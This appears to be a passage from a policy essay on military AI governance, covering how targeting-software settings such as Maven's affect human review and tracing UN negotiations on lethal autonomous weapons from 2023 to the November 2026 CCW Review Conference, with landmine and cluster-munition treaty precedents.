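Software like Maven affects how carefully people check its suggestions, even though it doesn't usually decide by itself whom to attack. NATO has not published how it set up its version, so the examples below illustrate the choices that any such system involves.

| Choice in the software | Arrangement with less checking | Arrangement with more checking |
|---|---|---|
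| Approval | One click approves a list | An officer approves each target separately |
| Evidence on the screen | A label and a confidence score | The original images, with any reports that contradict them |
| Expiry | A target stays approved until someone removes it | Approval lapses after a fixed time |
| Permission | Any trained analyst can approve | Only certain officers can, after legal advice |
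| Records | The final decision | The decision, the time it took and what the officer looked at |

Changing a setting that seems purely technical can make human review much weaker, even if the rules still require a person to check every mark the software makes. Suppose a program marks military vehicles in drone video and shows an analyst only those it detects with at least 90 per cent confidence. If this produces 50 marks an hour, the analyst has 72 seconds for each. If someone lowers the threshold to 60 per cent so as to miss fewer tanks, and the number of marks rises to 200 an hour, the analyst has 18 seconds for each, and more of the marks will be wrong.

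Bode and Huelss's argument that norms form through practice fits this case well. If a dozen forces buy the same software and keep its default settings, they will have the same approval procedure without having negotiated it. But the customer may be able to change most of these settings, in which case NATO's officers set the norm and Palantir only supplies the tools. NATO has not published the contract or the configuration, which one would need to know which is happening.

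A buyer can keep more of the decision for itself by writing the software's settings into the contract. For example, it could require separate approval for each target, a record of how long each approval took, and its consent before any update changes these settings. Such terms would be more precise than any of NATO's six principles, and an auditor could check them using the software's logs.

So far, there is limited evidence that Maven has become a standard across NATO. The alliance's central headquarters quickly bought and adopted the American platform, but member states remain free to buy other systems. The evidence would be stronger if several national forces changed their approval procedures to fit the software, or if rival suppliers redesigned their products around its data format.

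## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations, 2023 to November 2026

Diplomats in Geneva were trying to agree on how much human control an autonomous weapon needs, while armed forces bought targeting software and decided for themselves how officers should check it. In November 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) three years to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because the instrument could be a binding protocol or a voluntary code, governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could work on the same text.

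The group met formally for 30 days, ten in each year from 2024 to 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript, records the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, describing the process to a preparatory meeting in September 2026. In 2024 he had combined the states' proposals into one draft, which he then revised repeatedly and which diplomats called the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025 is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

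### Prohibitions and restrictions

The rolling text takes a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting how armed forces may use the rest. The European Union has repeatedly endorsed this approach, according to *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point.

The prohibitions cover weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or could never be used in line with international humanitarian law. They also cover any use in which the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. Most of this is already illegal, since no army may use an indiscriminate weapon of any kind. The clause about effects is more useful, because the effects of a weapon that chooses its own targets after launch are especially hard to anticipate and limit.

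The restrictions go further than existing law, but nearly all of them are recommendations. States should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also make sure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission, for example by learning while in use, and that someone can deactivate it or it deactivates itself.

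The imagined drone that searches a square for tanks would be legal under this text if the army could predict and limit its effects. Under it, the army should cap the number of attacks, in addition to the limits on time and area that Directive 3000.09 already requires. But the text has no figures, so one army might allow the drone two attacks and another army might allow 20.

*UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, criticised the September 2025 version for not prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. The December version recommends restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects". Taken literally, this would rule out using them to attack soldiers, but a state could ignore the recommendation without breaking any rule.

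### The disputes over "lethal" and "identify"

States spent much of 2025 arguing about which weapons the text should cover. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on the word "lethal", because it was in the group's mandate and title. Most states wanted to delete it, arguing that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it and that the word could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy equipment. The December text keeps the word but explains that a weapon still counts if a force can use it without killing anyone, as the International Committee of the Red Cross had suggested.

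The other argument was about whether a weapon must "identify" targets, as well as select and engage them, to count as autonomous. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three functions in the text and warned that without "identify" the text might cover ordinary guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand, Panama and Switzerland replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so the extra word could only narrow the text. For instance, a government might claim that its weapon wasn't covered because a person had identified the targets by loading a description of enemy tanks before launch.

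In den Bosch restored "identify" and tried to close that gap. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter from a feminist disarmament group, he added a sentence for states that feared a narrower text. Under that sentence, a weapon isn't excluded from the description just because a person set the parameters of its targets.

Before this change, the text was very close to the Pentagon's. The July 2024 version, which Article 36 (2024) reproduced with comments, described a weapon that can "select and engage a target without further intervention by a human operator". The American directive of 2012 uses the same words, except that it has "targets" instead of "a target". Article 36 wants a treaty that the United States opposes, but it welcomed the description. Both sides could use the directive's language even though they disagreed about whether a treaty should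 follow.

### "Context-appropriate human control and judgment"

The chair's phrase for the human role combined the campaigners' word, "control", with the American one, "judgment". Its qualifier, "context-appropriate", echoed the principle the group had added in 2019. Most states endorsed the phrase in 2025. India and Israel had reservations, partly because the phrase might require control and judgment at every stage from design to use.

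States still disagreed about whether the law requires human control and judgment. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that international humanitarian law already implies such a duty. The United States called human control and judgment useful guidance on how to comply with the law, but not a legal requirement. Under Austria's reading, a weapon without human control is already illegal, even without a new treaty, while under the American reading an army could meet its obligations in some other way.

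Successive drafts moved towards the American position. A November 2024 draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without such control and judgment, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the text had dropped the prohibition, instead describing control and judgment as "needed" for compliance and recommending that states ensure them. In den Bosch had also moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on measures specific to autonomous weapons.

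### Small groups inside the forum

Small groups of states were competing to shape the text before the mandate began. In March 2023 the three AUKUS members, Canada, Japan and South Korea tabled draft articles, and Poland joined them later. Their draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons that by design could not comply with existing law, and listed precautions for other autonomous weapons. It did not include a general requirement for human control. In May, 14 sponsors, including Argentina, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines and Uruguay, proposed a binding protocol based on "meaningful human control".

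The rolling text took something from several camps. Comparing its wording with older documents gives a rough idea of what came from where.

| Wording or idea in the December 2025 text | Earlier match | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| "Unintended bias, including bias in data sets" | The Pentagon's principles of 2020 and NATO's of 2021 | American and allied |
| Measures against automation bias | The Political Declaration of 2023 | Uncertain, since the term is common in research |
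| "Understandable human-machine interfaces" | Directive 3000.09 | American |
| Limits on targets, duration and area | The Red Cross's recommendations of 2021 | Red Cross |
| "Accountability cannot be transferred to machines" | The GGE's principles of 2019 | The forum itself |
| Self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms | The CCW's 1996 rules on landmines | The forum itself |

The passages that match American and allied texts are mostly advice on building weapons and training their operators. The Pentagon had the most experience in these areas, and few states had a reason to object. The limits on use, which matter more to campaigners, have a clearer precedent in the Red Cross's work.

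Eleven European governments, including France, Germany and Italy, also submitted a joint paper on the "human element" in August 2025. They supported both "control" and "judgment" and argued that the human involvement the law requires depends on context. The paper strengthened the chair's phrase, which was already in the draft by then.

The most successful of these efforts concerned procedure. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 parties, that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) documents how support for this position grew. By August 2026, 66 parties supported it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), and by early September 70 did, a majority of the 128 parties. The founders had agreed among themselves and then invited others to join, which is the usual minilateral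 method, and they added 28 parties in a year. But France and Germany had signed without Britain, and the main opponents of negotiations, including the United States and Russia, did not join.

### The votes in the General Assembly

Outside the CCW, a majority is enough. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted on both autonomous weapons and military AI.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
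|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| Military AI | 167 | 5: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 5: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |

The United States had voted for the previous resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2024. Bruun and colleagues attribute its change of vote, and Israel's move from abstaining to voting against, partly to the new US administration and greater international tension. Poland and Türkiye co-sponsored the resolution on military AI but abstained on the one on autonomous weapons, perhaps because it pointed towards new rules.

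The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". A separate resolution on military AI provided for three days of exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to companies and academics as well as every UN member. The exchanges were meant for sharing views on the Secretary-General's report, not for agreeing on a text.

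The Assembly could take up subjects that the CCW tends to leave out because of its focus on the law of war. In May 2025, 96 states attended two days of Assembly consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where they discussed police use and the danger that armed groups would acquire the weapons. Even so, most governments preferred to continue the talks in Geneva.

### The report of September 2026

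The GGE's last week began on 31 August 2026. On 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a new draft and explained his changes, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters because neither "shall" nor "should" was acceptable. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the subject to possible future negotiations.

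Armenia regretted that the draft did not deal with transfers of autonomous weapons. Switzerland called the text the minimum needed to move forward and warned against further cuts. Brazil, Canada, France and South Korea said they could accept it more or less as it stood.

More cuts followed in the final report. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the deletions, which include references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The scope also narrowed from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, but doesn't specify which states wanted each deletion.

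Reliability, explainability and traceability all appear in the headings of NATO's principles, and the Pentagon had two of them on its own list. These allied terms reached a draft before the whole CCW but were later cut. If the United States sought these cuts, it was removing terms it had helped spread among its allies.

The group did agree on a description of autonomous weapons. On the final day, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, In den Bosch recorded the delegations' understanding that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not what it was designed to do. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the description by marketing an autonomous drone as a supervised one.

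In den Bosch also distinguished, as the Pentagon's 2023 directive does, between a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen and a category within which the weapon chooses. The drone searching for any tank in its square therefore counts as autonomous under the GGE's text too. The directive is probably the source of the phrase, although In den Bosch didn't say who had proposed it.

The new wording on the human role was "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier phrase but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye recorded a much narrower reading, saying that the words set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. It also said that the report should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Because Türkiye is the leading seller of armed drones, its statement limits the value of the consensus.

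Delegates agreed to stop the clock on 4 September so they could finish the report that night. They produced a description of autonomous weapons that China, Russia and the United States all accepted, nearly 14 years after the Pentagon wrote its own.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse its work and decide by consensus what to do next. At the preparatory meeting, Austria argued that another mandate to discuss the issue would solve nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should choose its own methods of human control. China supported developing the rules further and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not ask for a treaty.

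The conference opened on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

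Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument". Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye resisted binding rules alongside the United States. NATO members were thus on both sides of the debate over binding law, five years after agreeing on common principles.

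Supporters of a protocol softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, negotiators announced that the GGE would "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028. The decision doesn't describe the instrument as legally binding, and states will settle its legal force later.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement that *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark dismissed it as "an empty agreement" and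 urged states to take the issue elsewhere.

The new mandate is for an instrument, while the old one was only for elements of one, so the Swiss description has some basis. But any party can still block agreement on a text, and the states that opposed a treaty in November have given no sign that they will accept one in 2028.

### Treaties made without consensus

Governments frustrated with the CCW have negotiated outside it before. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada invited other governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. A core group that included Austria, Norway and South Africa prepared the negotiations, and Austria wrote the first drafts. At the final negotiations, in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions, failed to get them and withdrew.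 In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It launched separate talks after the CCW's 2006 review conference declined to negotiate a ban, and 107 states adopted a treaty in May 2008. The core group included Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, all of which in 2026 led the call for a protocol on autonomous weapons.

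These small groups started broad, binding treaties in under two years. Unlike AUKUS or NATO, they wanted a ban and invited every state that would accept one. Most of the founders were not among the main makers or users of the weapons.

The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions had large effects even though China, Russia and the United States joined neither. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost ended. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, though they have risen since. The United States, though not a member, used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991. Members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, nearly 1.5 million weapons.

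The bans on cluster munitions and landmines have been weaker where states fear invasion. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could follow this route or, as Bruun and colleagues note, go to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a vote in 2013, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on it. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the CCW's 128 parties would be enough. Seventy had backed negotiations by September 2026. By the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, though some may not be CCW parties.

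Such a treaty would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons than to landmines, because inspectors can count and destroy landmines, while a weapon's software can change after an inspection. Many armies also thought they could do without landmines by the 1990s, whereas Russia and Ukraine now depend on drones and keep automating them. The treaty might still change what its members buy, which would give manufacturers that wanted their business a reason to build in the required limits. Its effect on the armies of non-members would depend on whether autonomous attacks came to seem as disreputable as landmines did.
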